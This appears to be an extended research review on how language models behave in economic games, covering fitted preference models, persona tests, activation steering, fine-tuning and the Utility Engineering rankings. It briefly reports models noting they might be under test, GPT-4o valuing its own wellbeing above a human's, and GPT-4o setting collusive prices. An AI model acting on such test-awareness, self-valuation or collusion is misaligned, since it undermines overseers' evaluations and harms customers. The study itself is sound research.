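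A general selfish preference explains R1's behaviour poorly. R1 gave 28% of its points in the dictator game and always gave up points to punish the player who had harmed someone else, and a selfish player would do neither. Its behaviour is even harder to explain because it gave in the dictator game but refused to in Li and Shirado's public-goods game, where the giver loses less for each point others receive. In the dictator game, the giver loses one point for each point the partner receives. In the public-goods game, a player who contributes 100 points loses 50 and gives the other three players 150 in total, a loss of only a third of a point for each point given.

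Inequality aversion could partly reconcile these choices. If one player contributes and the other three keep their points, the contributor ends with 50 points and the others with 150 each. Someone who dislikes being behind would therefore contribute only if they expected others to do the same. Li and Shirado didn't ask the models what they expected.

Standard game theory explains more of the pattern. Textbooks present the public-goods game and the prisoner's dilemma as games in which keeping or defecting always pays more. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the models' explanations for their contributions. They found that 36% of o1-mini's explanations used ideas such as the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice, compared with 4% of the cooperative models' explanations. R1's gifts in the dictator game also look learned. They averaged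 27.6 points, close to the published human average, but their standard deviation was only 4.2, whereas individual people more often give nothing or half.

This explanation doesn't account for everything o1 did. The model contributed more when the researchers gave the players more points and when its group included GPT-4o, even though the textbook answer in a single round is to keep everything, however large the sum.

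Some evidence suggests that the models assume a self-interested goal. Li and Shirado don't tell the model to maximize anything, and their prompt describes preferable strategies as uncertain. Yet in a published example of GPT-4o's five-step reasoning, the last step is to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues may encourage the same assumption by showing each player its cumulative payoff and rank and, when it chooses a group, telling it to reason deeply about the best strategy.

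However, maximizing payoff is also a stated goal in 85% of the cooperative models' explanations for contributing. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, justified a contribution of 20 tokens partly by saying that it would maximize its own payoff. In a full group of seven, each token returns only 0.23 tokens to the contributor, so this was true only if rewards from other players made up the rest. The cooperative and uncooperative models may therefore have differed less in their goals than in their beliefs about how the game worked.

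As in the earlier games, the models' explanations can't settle the question. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) reports changes in behaviour whose cause wasn't clearly identified in the models' written reasoning. For closed models, researchers see only a summary of the reasoning. Models also sometimes wrote that they might be in a test, particularly GLM 5.3, whose full reasoning was available.

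Researchers could get better evidence by changing the instructions. They could tell a model to maximize its own points, tell it to maximize the group's points, or tell it that the points are worthless and it has no goal. A model that keeps its points only when told to maximize them is following an instruction. If it also keeps them when told it has no goal, an assumption that it should maximize its points doesn't explain its behavior. To test whether a model is repeating a textbook answer, researchers could disguise the game without changing its payoffs or the stated goal.

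The closest test changed both the cover story and the goal. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues described the game as a community project, and o1-mini's free-riding fell from 69% to 46%. But the new prompt also asked players to consider the best approach for themselves "and potentially for the community's overall success". The researchers ran this version only once. Affonso planned to vary both the goal and the cover story but didn't do so at scale.

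The most plausible explanation, given the existing evidence, is that many reasoning models recognize a social dilemma and work out the best individual move, often assuming that the task requires this. Ordinary models aren't necessarily more generous, since *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) cites work in which models sometimes contributed the same amount even when the public good returned nothing. Some of their apparent generosity may therefore be a failure to respond to the payoffs.

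### Are people more generous when they decide quickly?

Li and Shirado borrowed their title from a 2012 paper by Rand, Greene and Nowak, who found that people cooperated more when they decided quickly or relied on intuition. *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?* summarizes the hypothesis that people develop an intuition to cooperate because cooperation usually benefits them in daily life, and that they act selfishly only after reflection. On this view, a person who stops to think about an anonymous game can notice that the usual reasons to cooperate are missing.

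Later experiments have given the idea mixed support. *Is intuition really cooperative?* describes a meta-analysis by Rand that included 27 studies that manipulated decision time. None of the 12 run by groups unaffiliated with the original team found that time pressure increased cooperation. The paper also reports a positive result of its own, the first independent one to its authors' knowledge. In *The role of trust in the social heuristics hypothesis*, time pressure had no significant effect.

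Part of the dispute is about whether a time limit prevents reflection. Capraro and Cococcioni (2016), in *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, point out that earlier experiments often gave people ten seconds to decide but unlimited time to read the instructions first. When Capraro and Cococcioni limited the time for instructions as well, people cooperated less in a one-round prisoner's dilemma.

*Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas* notes that excluding people who miss the deadline can also distort the result. If people who find the decision difficult are more likely to answer late, the remaining group is no longer comparable with the people who had no deadline.

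The similarity between people and models is therefore weaker than Li and Shirado's title suggests. In one of the 2012 studies, the difference between fast and slow deciders was 0.40 standard deviations, which is small compared with a fall from 96% to 20%. The experiments also restrict different things. A person with a few seconds to decide may not have understood the rules, whereas a model that answers without written reasoning has still processed the entire prompt. The model only lacks the chance to write down intermediate steps, such as the calculation that contributing 100 points returns only 50.

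## Separating what a model prefers from its mistakes

Suppose a model divides $100 many times and gives away $30 on average. It may prefer a 70–30 split and choose one every time. It may prefer an equal split but misread the question in 40% of its replies and keep everything in those. Or it may prefer to keep everything but answer at random 60% of the time, giving away an average of $50 in those replies. The average gift is the same in each case, although the preferences are very different.

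The individual replies are more informative than their average, since only the model that wants a 70–30 split gives exactly $30 each time. But even complete data on behavior don't fully reveal what a model prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe behavior as the result of a reward function (what the chooser wants) and a planner (how the chooser turns wants into actions). They prove that any behavior fits any reward function if the planner is strange enough. A model that always gives $30 might like that outcome best, or it might like it least and always pick its least favorite outcome. More observations can't rule out the second account, and a preference for simple explanations doesn't help, because the two accounts are about equally complex. An observer therefore has to assume something about the chooser's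 goals or mistakes that the data can't show.

Economists have the same dispute about people. A player may contribute in a public-goods game out of kindness or out of confusion. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, most participants showed confusion about the payoffs when they played with computerized groupmates. Another team reported that at most 4% of its participants misunderstood the game. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) replied in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that 74% of participants in one of that team's experiments answered a different comprehension question wrongly after passing a quiz on the rules.

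### One formula for wants and another for errors

For language models, the most direct attempt to separate the two comes from Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, who estimate preferences and errors together. They assume that a player who ends with X tokens, while its partner ends with Y and the environment gains or loses E units, has the utility

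U = {m × [(1 − a)X + aY] − q × |X − Y| + w × E} / 10.

The weight m is the importance of money, whoever receives it, and a is the share of that weight that goes to the partner's money, from 0 (only the player's own tokens count) to 1 (only the partner's do). The weight w is the importance of the environment. Dividing by 10, the number of tokens a player receives each round, only sets the unit.

The inequality weight q can be positive or negative. Take a player with m = 0.5, a = 0 and q = 0.5. Having 10 tokens while the partner has none is worth 0 to this player, and having 5 tokens each is worth 0.25, so it prefers equality. If q is −0.5, the unequal outcome is worth 1 and the equal one is still worth 0.25. This player likes the gap itself and would give up some of its own money to widen it. Unlike Fehr and Schmidt's formula, this one gives a gap the same weight whether the player is ahead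 or behind.

The sizes of the weights m, q and w must add up to 1, because choices alone can't separate their scale from the amount of noise.

Five further parameters describe how a player can fall short of its own preferences:

- **Imprecision:** the player chooses by the softmax rule, so a slightly worse action is a more likely mistake than a much worse one.
- **Lapses:** with some probability, the player picks any available action at random.
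- **Discounting:** later rounds count for less than the current one.
- **Short-sightedness:** in some decisions, the player considers only the current round.
- **Repetition:** the player tends to repeat its previous action, or to avoid it.

The experimenter's temperature setting can't replace the first of these parameters. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, each choice was a single token, so the temperature determined the amount of noise. But a model that reasons before it answers can also make mistakes in its reasoning.

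### Estimating both at once

The researchers used Bayesian inference, which weighs every combination of preferences and errors by how well it explains the observed choices. For example, suppose a model divides $100 ten times in steps of $10. It gives nothing four times, and $10, $20, $50, $60, $70 and $90 once each, for an average of $30. If it wants to keep everything but chooses at random 60% of the time, the probability of giving nothing is 45%. If it wants a 70–30 split and chooses at random equally often, the probability is only 5%. The other six gifts are equally likely either way, so the four zeros make the ten choices about 4,800 times as likely if the model wants to keep everything than if it wants a 70–30 split.

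The method multiplies this kind of evidence by a prior, which is how plausible each combination was before any choices were observed. Abels and colleagues treated all mixtures of weights as equally plausible beforehand but assumed that errors were probably small. For instance, their prior for the lapse rate has a mean of 20% and treats lower rates as more plausible than higher ones. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable.

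The result is a range of combinations. A low contribution can come from indifference to the partner, short-sightedness or discounting. If several of these explanations fit the data, the range includes all of them, and the estimate of *a* becomes less certain.

### Games with a scripted partner

The researchers tested three open models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each played three games of one to five rounds with a scripted partner. In every round, both players received 10 tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10. The prompt described the partner's rule, such as copying the model's last choice. This is an advantage over most public-goods experiments, where a model may contribute little only because it predicts that the others will contribute little.

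In the public-goods game, each contributed token returned between 0.525 and 0.975 tokens to the contributor and an amount in the same range to the partner. Contributions helped the environment in some versions and harmed it in others, so helping the partner sometimes meant harming the environment.

The second game, a collective-risk dilemma, required the players to contribute a combined total of 5, 10 or 15 tokens. If they fell short, they risked losing some or all of what they had kept. A player could therefore contribute out of self-interest. If the group is 4 tokens short and faces a 50% risk of losing everything, a player who keeps all 10 tokens ends the round with 5 on average, but one who contributes the missing 4 is sure to end with 6.

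In the third game, the players drew on a shared resource. Each unit of effort earned less as total effort rose, and the resource could collapse if they took too much.

The researchers created 500 versions of each game by varying the returns, risks, starting inequality and partner rules. A fixed pot can't provide this variety, so Cook and colleagues could not determine their inequality weights from dictator games alone. The researchers had each model play 100 versions ten times each to measure how much its choices varied, and the other 400 once.

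Separately, the models took fifteen elicitation tests, which are sets of one-off choices designed to reveal a preference directly. Most of the tests come from research on people. The fifteen include dictator-style choices, budget-choice tasks, and choices between keeping tokens and paying to retire carbon emission permits.

### Checking the estimates against personas

Nobody knows a model's true preferences, so the researchers assigned preferences to the models and checked whether the method could find them. They wrote 24 persona prompts covering different mixtures of the four concerns. One persona cares only about its own material outcome, another only about the environment, and another wants the two players' payoffs to be as different as possible. The prompts describe these priorities in words, without numbers.

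The table compares the intended weights with the average estimates.

| Weight | Intended | Estimated from games | Estimated from tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's share (a) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Partner's share (a) | 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Inequality (q) | −1 | −0.99 | −0.97 |
| Inequality (q) | −0.5 | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| Inequality (q) | 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Money (m) | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Money (m) | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
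| Money (m) | 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |

The method clearly distinguished selfish personas from selfless ones, and personas that preferred equality from those that preferred inequality. It was much worse at distinguishing mixed priorities. In the games, personas meant to give money a weight of one third got almost the same average estimate as those meant to give it one half. The correlation between intended and estimated weights was still 0.87 to 0.92 in the three games and 0.83 in the tests, but many of the intended weights were at the extremes, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.

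The estimates also varied between games. The purely environmental persona should have a w of 1. Its estimated w was 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma and 0.88 in the public-goods game, but only 0.42 in the shared-resource game.

The estimated preferences may differ from the targets because the method inferred the wrong preferences from the choices, or because the model didn't adopt the persona as intended. For example, a prompt that asks for a balance between one's own payoff, equality and the environment doesn't say that each should have a weight of one third, so a model could follow it using other weights. There is some evidence for the second cause. When the researchers fixed the preferences at their intended values and estimated only the errors, their predictions for unseen versions of the same game were worse than when they estimated both. The models therefore seem to have departed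 systematically from the targets.

Artificial choosers would give a cleaner test of the method because their programmed preferences are known exactly. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) ran such a test on its own utility model and recovered some parameters better than others. For the self-interest parameter, the correlation between true and recovered values was only 0.39. Abels and colleagues report no such test.

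### Ignoring the errors

To test whether the error terms mattered, the researchers also estimated preferences assuming a player who plans perfectly and almost never errs. This made predictions for unseen versions worse on every measure, including how often they matched the model's action. The paper doesn't compare the two sets of preference weights, so it is unclear how much ignoring mistakes would have distorted them.

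The error-free player is also a very weak baseline. It is so precise that an action worth a hundredth of a token less than the best one can be about 22,000 times less likely, so any model that sometimes varies its answer will fit it badly. A more useful comparison would estimate the preferences together with imprecision alone, then add the other errors one at a time. Without it, we can't tell whether the formula needs short-sightedness or repetition.

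### Predicting one game from another

If the estimated weights describe something stable, they should also predict choices in a different game. The researchers applied all the parameters fitted in one game to another without adjustment, and compared the predictions with those of a player that perfectly maximizes the persona's intended preferences. In most comparisons, the transferred parameters predicted the model's actual choice more often. The exceptions were Qwen's choices in the shared-resource game, and Muse's in the public-goods game when the parameters came from the shared-resource game. Parameters from the collective-risk dilemma best predicted choices in the other two games.

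This is better evidence than a good fit within one game, but it has two weaknesses. The preferences and the error parameters were carried over together from one game to the other, so some of the success may come from habits such as repeating the last action. The models also had the same persona prompt in both games. With a prompt to care only about the environment, for example, they will choose similarly in both games because they are following the same instruction.

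Prediction can also fail when the kind of task changes. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices between pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in different countries. The utilities predicted 94% of new choices of the same kind. But when the researchers offered those outcomes as rewards for good writing, the models wrote no better for outcomes they had ranked high than for those they had ranked low.

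### The models without a persona

The models' own tendencies are easier to see in the control condition, where the prompt contained no persona. In the tests, all three models valued the partner's money about as much as their own and gave the environment a high weight. But in the games, the partner's share was close to zero for every model, and the environment counted for much less. If the partner's share were exactly zero, a player would not give up a tenth of a token to bring its partner nine tenths.

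Poor planning can't explain this difference, because even in the final round of a game, when there is nothing left to plan, the models earned more for themselves than their test answers predicted. Inequality aversion had little influence in either setting, although it had seemed to explain the equal splits in dictator games.

The models may be more selfish when a decision involves another player, but the design allows other explanations. They may treat a game as a contest for points and a test as a question about their values. A model could also reasonably care less about its partner here than about the recipient in a dictator game, because the prompt described a partner that followed a fixed rule. Researchers give people computerized groupmates because a computer can't benefit from a gift.

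The estimates also depend on the assumed formula. Like Fehr and Schmidt's, this formula cannot account for a player who prefers a 70–30 split of a fixed sum, unless that split exactly ties with others in value. If the first model in the opening example gave exactly $30 every time, the method would have to treat that choice as a mistake, even though its consistency suggests it was deliberate.

Indifference causes a similar problem. Because the weights must add up to 1, the formula always represents a player as caring about something. One of the 24 personas cares about none of the four outcomes, so no set of weights describes it, and the researchers had to leave it out of the comparison with targets. If a model without a persona were equally indifferent, the method would still produce weights for it and attribute the randomness of its choices to imprecision or lapses.

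Abels and colleagues acknowledge that joint estimation doesn't prove there is only one way to separate preferences from errors. They also used only one wording for each persona and one description of each game. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) found that changing a persona's description changed how models played even when the payoffs stayed the same, so another wording might have produced different weights. Rewording matters even more in the control condition, where similar results across many neutral descriptions of the same game would be evidence of a preference that no instruction had supplied.

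## Where generosity comes from: internal features and training

Fitted weights summarize a model's choices but don't show what inside the model produced them. To investigate that, researchers have to change the model while keeping the question the same. They can alter its activations (the numbers it computes while reading a prompt) for one answer, or change the model permanently through further training.

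### Finding features linked to giving

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* takes the first approach with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model. The researchers compared two prompts for the dictator game that differ only in calling the model a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. Llama's average gift, calculated from its next-token probabilities, was 49.1% with the generous prompt, 22.1% with the selfish one, and 46.4% when the prompt used neither word. The two prompts therefore mostly contrast Llama's ordinary behavior with selfish behavior.

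Each of Llama's 32 layers represents the text as lists of 4,096 numbers, one list per token. A single number is hard to interpret because it contributes to many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from about 262,000 per layer. Many features match something recognizable, such as sadness or an equal split.

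The researchers searched the catalogue in four steps:

1. In each layer, they subtracted the list for the selfish prompt from the list for the generous one.
2. They scored each feature by how far this difference extended in the feature's direction.
3. They repeated this with eight more pairs of prompts, which changed the sum of money, the phrasing or the adjectives, and kept only features that scored highly every time with the same sign.
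4. They took the 2,048 features with the highest average scores, which is 0.024% of the catalogue.

The researchers then labelled each feature by the words it makes more likely. About two thirds of the features they classed as strategic promote words such as "zero" and "minimal", which they count as self-interest. The rest promote words such as "split" and "equal", which they count as fairness. Features for negative sentiment, such as "sad" and "hate", were about nine times as common as features for positive sentiment. The researchers suggest that giving may have more to do with avoiding guilt than with moral satisfaction. But changing the sentiment features barely affected how much Llama gave, so their results give this idea little support.

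### Raising and suppressing the features

To test whether the features affect giving, the researchers ran Llama on the generous prompt but replaced the values of selected features with those recorded under the selfish prompt. This reduced giving, and the reverse replacement increased giving under the selfish prompt.

Most of the effect came from 328 features that are relatively active in multi-step reasoning tasks, such as school mathematics. Replacing their values under the generous prompt lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points. Replacing 327 features associated with quicker judgments lowered it by 1.0 point, and replacing a random set of the same size lowered it by 0.6. The 328 features therefore explain little more than a third of the 27-point gap between the two prompts.

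The researchers also combined the 655 features in these two groups into a steering vector and added it to Llama's activations under the neutral prompt. The vector moved gifts toward an equal split when added in the generous direction and toward zero when added in the selfish direction.

Steering Llama toward generosity with the same vector also raised its contributions to a public good and its offers in the ultimatum game. In a trust game, where the other player receives three times what Llama sends and may return some of it, Llama sent 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% when steered toward generosity and 2.8% when steered toward selfishness. The steering vector of Cook and colleagues also carried over from currency trading to the dictator game. Llama therefore seems to reuse some internal processes across games, which a memorized answer to one prompt wouldn't explain.

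### Generosity or a larger number

In all these games, the model states an amount to give, send or contribute, so the more generous answer is always the larger number. The vector could therefore represent generosity or, in part, a tendency to write larger numbers.

When Llama played the responder in the ultimatum game, pushing it in the generous direction raised the minimum offer it would accept. Caring more about the proposer's payoff would have lowered that minimum. A stronger preference for equal shares would explain the increase, but so would a tendency to choose larger numbers.

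The labels don't show whether the features represent fairness or only numbers, because a feature that promotes "0" counts as self-interested and one that promotes "50" counts as fair. Such features could well be active in school mathematics for reasons unrelated to fairness. As a check, the researchers applied the vector to three numerical puzzles and found negligible changes. This is evidence against a general shift in numbers, but each puzzle has one correct answer and one tempting wrong answer, so Llama's original answer may have been too probable for the vector to change. A better check would be to ask the model how much it keeps. Steering toward generosity should then lower the number, while steering toward larger numbers would raise it.

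Llama's unsteered choices are also hard to reconcile with a stable concern for the other player. It gave away 46.4% when the recipient received one dollar for each dollar sent, but only 16.4% when the recipient received three. In the second case, sending 25% would have equalized payoffs if the recipient returned nothing. Concern for the other player's payoff, or an expectation of getting some money back, would have been a reason to send more.

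### Directions for gender, age and framing

In *Computational Basis of Large Language Models’ Decision Making in Social Simulation*, Ma (2026) looks for the internal effects of particular details in the prompt. The same Llama model played 1,000 dictator games in which Ma randomly varied the persona's gender and age, whether the player would meet the recipient afterwards, and whether the rules allowed taking as well as giving. In the 571 games where Llama calculated the final amounts correctly, it gave nothing 35% of the time and half of the transferable money 65% of the time.

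To find a direction for gender, Ma averaged the activations separately for games with male personas and games with female personas, then subtracted one average from the other. Ma then removed the overlap with the directions for the other variables. The "decision" direction is the difference between the activations when Llama gives half and when it gives nothing. The part of the gender direction that lies along the decision direction measures how strongly gender shifts Llama toward giving.

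Ma then added multiples of that part to the activations while Llama played, and reports that this can substantially change how a variable relates to the decision. But the method cannot show that the concept of gender caused the change. If v is the direction for gender and d is the decision direction, the added vector is

α × [(v · d) / (d · d)] × d,

where α is the chosen strength. The bracket is a single number, so the added vector always points along d. If the bracket is 0.02 for gender and 0.2 for framing in the same layer, gender at strength 10 and framing at strength 1 are exactly the same intervention. Success shows that pushing Llama along its decision direction changes its decision, whichever variable supplied the number.

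Adding the whole gender direction would better test the effect of gender. Ma considered this but chose the narrower intervention because the whole direction might also change Llama's style or reasoning.

### What control over a choice shows

These interventions show that a tendency to give has an internal basis that researchers can change without changing the prompt, but they don't show that the model cares about the recipient. Even a model that was only continuing a text about the other player would have to represent the difference between selfish and generous people to predict how each would divide money. Strengthening its representation of either trait should therefore change its answer.

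Like the steering vector of Cook and colleagues, these features were found using contrasting instructions, so they may not be what makes Llama give without a persona. Steering Llama in the selfish direction also reduces that giving, but it could do so by adding selfishness rather than removing whatever made Llama give. Switching off only the fairness features under a neutral prompt would be more informative. If giving then fell sharply, those features would be necessary for Llama's ordinary generosity. That result would identify a cause of the giving, but it would not show whether the recipient's welfare matters to the model.

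### Training for ethics and attitudes to risk

Further training can change a disposition that the training examples never mention. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) fine-tuned three versions of Mistral 7B on examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers respectively, and a fourth on all three kinds. When asked about its attitude to risk, the original model mostly described itself as risk-neutral. The fourth version described itself as risk-averse 98% of the time, and it stayed cautious even when the prompt told it to love risk.

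This version also invested less of an imaginary $10 in an asset that was equally likely to double the stake or lose it. The asset's expected gain is zero, so even slight risk aversion is a reason to invest nothing, and the amounts invested are weak evidence of how strong the aversion was.

Part of the shift may be that the models became more noncommittal in general. When they forecast companies' investment from transcripts of earnings calls, the average score fell from 0.124 for the original model to 0.050 for the harmless version and 0.001 for the version with all three qualities, which hardly made a forecast at all.

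The follow-up, *AI as Decision-Maker* (2025), covers 50 models and uses a more informative bet, with a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the stake and a 67% chance of losing it. Each dollar invested gains 15.5 cents on average, so a player who ignores risk invests everything. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, and found that a 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. Because the result holds across five models, it is unlikely to be a peculiarity of Mistral.

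Training can also target risk attitudes directly, as Buchanan and Foster did with portfolios. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, found that direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, could make models treat losses more rationally. None of these studies measures generosity, but they make it plausible that ethical training affects giving as a side effect.

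### Training a payoff-maximizer and a moral agent

Lu and colleagues trained GPT-4o to follow a utility function. They made two versions, each from 400 worked examples of a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. One version was to maximize its own payoff. The other was to follow *homo moralis*, a formula that also asks what would happen if everyone acted the same way:

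U = (1 − κ) × (own expected payoff, given what others are likely to do) + κ × (own expected payoff if the other player followed the same strategy).

The researchers set κ, the weight on the moral question, to 0.5. In one of their test games, both players get 75 if both cooperate and 30 if both defect, and a defector gets 90 against a cooperator's 10. The player is equally likely to move first or second. Against people who play as participants did in an earlier experiment, always defecting earns 43.2 on average, while cooperating when first and returning cooperation when second earns 36.5. The payoff-maximizer therefore defects. The moral agent also considers what each strategy would earn if everyone followed it, which is 30 for defecting and 75 for cooperating. It averages the two payoffs for each strategy, getting 36.6 for defecting and 55.8 for cooperating, and so cooperates.

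The table shows how often people, the original GPT-4o and the two trained versions made each choice, averaged over six sets of payoffs per game. In this trust game the first player either invests or doesn't, and in this ultimatum game the proposer chooses between an equal split and one fixed unequal split.

| Choice | People | GPT-4o | Payoff-maximizer | Moral agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate first | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
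| Prisoner's dilemma: return cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Trust game: invest | 44% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Trust game: return money | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Ultimatum game: propose equal split | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Ultimatum game: accept unequal split | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

Training had the clearest effect on how often the model returned cooperation, which fell from 98% to zero in the payoff-maximizer. By contrast, GPT-4o's cooperation had stayed high when a short prompt described it as purely self-interested.

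But neither version reliably learned its utility function. In all six prisoner's dilemmas, the payoff-maximizer cooperated when it moved first and defected when it moved second, although its stated beliefs implied that it should defect in both roles. Lu and colleagues suspect that their training examples contained too many cases where cooperating first gave the higher payoff. The model may have learned the most common answer instead of the calculation.

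The ultimatum results are further from the target. In the most unequal version, the responder gets 15 by accepting and 10 by refusing. A payoff-maximizer should accept, and so should *homo moralis*, which according to the paper accepts any offer. But training on a different game led the payoff-maximizer to refuse every time, and the moral agent accepted only 2% of the time, compared with 54% for the original GPT-4o and 81% for people.

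The two versions differed outside the games. In dilemmas about self-driving cars, both approved of saving the larger number of people. The payoff-maximizer was less willing to buy such a car when its own family would be at risk, whereas the moral agent's answers didn't depend on who the passengers were.

In a simulated market with two sellers, the original GPT-4o set the highest prices, close to monopoly levels, when the prompt implicitly encouraged collusion. The moral agent set the lowest prices. A model that cooperates readily with the other player can therefore raise prices for customers, who aren't in the game.

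### Does human-feedback training make models generous?

Cook and colleagues, Araujo and Uhlig, and Gu all suggested that human-feedback training contributes to the fair or generous choices in their experiments. A direct test would give the same dictator and ultimatum games to a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and to the version its developer then trained with human feedback. None of them ran this test, and there is little evidence for the claim. Ouyang and colleagues came closest, but they studied risk and did the ethical training themselves.

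Other results at least show that a developer's training does not always produce a generous model. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, OpenAI's small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated, though they accepted unequal offers. These models differ from GPT-4o in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of human feedback.

A base model often ignores instructions, so many of its written answers would be unusable. Researchers could instead read its next-token probabilities, as the altruism study did. Llama 3.1 8B would be convenient because both its base and fine-tuned versions are public. If the base model spread its probability over many amounts and the fine-tuned version concentrated on half, fine-tuning would be the likely cause. If the base model already favoured half, the tendency would have come from its pretraining text. Developers usually fine-tune a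 model on example conversations before they use human ratings, so researchers would also need a version from between those two stages to tell which one made the difference.

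## From choices to values: fitted utilities and their critics

A dictator game shows how a model divides $100, but not how it ranks a fall in world poverty against a government shutdown. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured such rankings in 23 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers concluded that large models have value systems in a meaningful sense, and that these systems become more coherent as models become more capable.

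### Utilities fitted to thousands of choices

The researchers, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. Each prompt described two outcomes and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only the answers A and B. The model answered 20 times per pair, ten times in each order, and the researchers recorded the percentage of answers that favored each outcome. They fitted the utilities to 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs, concentrating on pairs that looked close in utility or involved outcomes they had rarely tested.

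They fitted a model named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in which an outcome has no single fixed utility. Each time the outcome comes up, its utility is a new draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and the chooser picks whichever outcome has the higher draw. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. McFadden's model, which Buchanan and Foster applied to portfolios, works the same way with a differently shaped disturbance. If the two means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the chooser picks the better outcome 84% of the time. If both variances are 2, the figure falls to 69%.

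Three measures show how coherent the choices are. Average confidence is the share of replies that chose the more popular outcome in each pair. The cycle rate is how often a model prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Accuracy is how often the fitted utilities predict the model's majority choice on pairs left out of the fitting.

The NeurIPS 2025 version of *Utility Engineering* compares GPT-4o with a program that answers at random. GPT-4o's average confidence was 90.3% and its accuracy was 92.0%, compared with 58.7% and 50.3% for the random program. The random program's confidence is above 50% because 20 coin flips rarely split evenly. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, whereas a quarter of triples would if the choices were coin flips.

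Accuracy correlated at 0.76 with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Part of this correlation could come from better reading. Most people would rank $500,000 above $10 and a kayak above an asteroid impact, so a model that misunderstands fewer descriptions will contradict itself less, whatever it values. A model that only predicted what a typical person prefers would also score well on all three measures.

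The results for gambles are harder to explain by better reading. Under expected-utility theory, the utility of a 50% chance of $100, and otherwise nothing, is the average of the utilities of $100 and nothing. More capable models came closer to this rule, with a correlation of −0.87 between exam score and error. The trend also appeared when the prompt named an uncertain event, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election, and the model had to judge the probabilities itself. People often break the rule, so a model wouldn't obviously learn it by imitating them, although it could have learned it from textbooks.

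Later models also choose coherently. Zhou and Ackerman repeated the procedure in 2026 with seven models and four kinds of outcome, involving religions, animals, countries and policies. In all 28 combinations, the fitted utilities predicted between 88.9% and 100% of new choices. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, averaged 93.6%, about the same as DeepSeek-V3.2 at 93.4% and GPT-5.4-mini at 94.3%. High coherence no longer requires a very large model, at least when the outcomes are all of one kind.

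### How many lives for one

The most widely disputed result concerns the rate at which a model trades one good for another. Mazeika and colleagues asked about different quantities N of a good, such as lives saved in a particular country, and fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln(N) + b.

The slope a measures how much the model responds to numbers, and b is the utility of a single unit. To find how many American lives the model treats as equal to one Japanese life, set the two utilities equal. If both curves have the same slope, the answer is

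N = exp[(b for Japan − b for the United States) / a].

By this method, GPT-4o valued roughly ten American lives the same as one Japanese life. It also ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and both above lives in the United States. With a slope of 0.5, a rate of ten to one requires a gap of 1.15 between the two values of b. If the slope is 0.25, the same gap gives a rate of about 100 to one.

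A large exchange rate can come from a strong preference between countries or from weak sensitivity to the number of deaths. Someone who sees little difference between one death and ten will appear willing to sacrifice many people in one country to save a few in another, even if they only slightly prefer the second country. The rate alone doesn't show which explains GPT-4o's choices, and the two call for different remedies.

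The same calculation implied that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers acknowledge that the model may deny such rankings when asked directly.

### Do models' utilities grow more alike?

Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models had more similar utilities. For each model, they calculated how much its utilities differed from those of the four models with the nearest exam scores. The differences shrank as scores rose, with a correlation of −0.98. The researchers suggest that the models' values converge because their training text overlaps.

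A drop in random error would produce the same pattern without any change in values. Suppose two models share one underlying ranking, but random error accounts for half the variation in each model's fitted utilities. Their utilities will then have a correlation of 0.5. If error falls to a tenth of the variation, the correlation rises to 0.9. Weaker models answer less consistently, so this difference in error probably explains some of the apparent convergence. The correlation of −0.98 is also weaker evidence than it appears, because neighbouring groups of five share most of their members.

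The researchers also point out that each prompt describes an observation without specifying what the rest of the world is like. A model that assumes doctors have already cured cancer may assign little utility to the news that they have. Two models with the same values but different assumptions could therefore have different fitted utilities.

### Putting prices on moral answers

Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, looked for coherence in moral judgments with a method closer to the budget-choice task. In October 2024, Seror asked 39 models how far they agreed, from 0 to 5, with five statements. They concerned whether it is acceptable to

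- withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm
- let machines make moral decisions if they are more efficient
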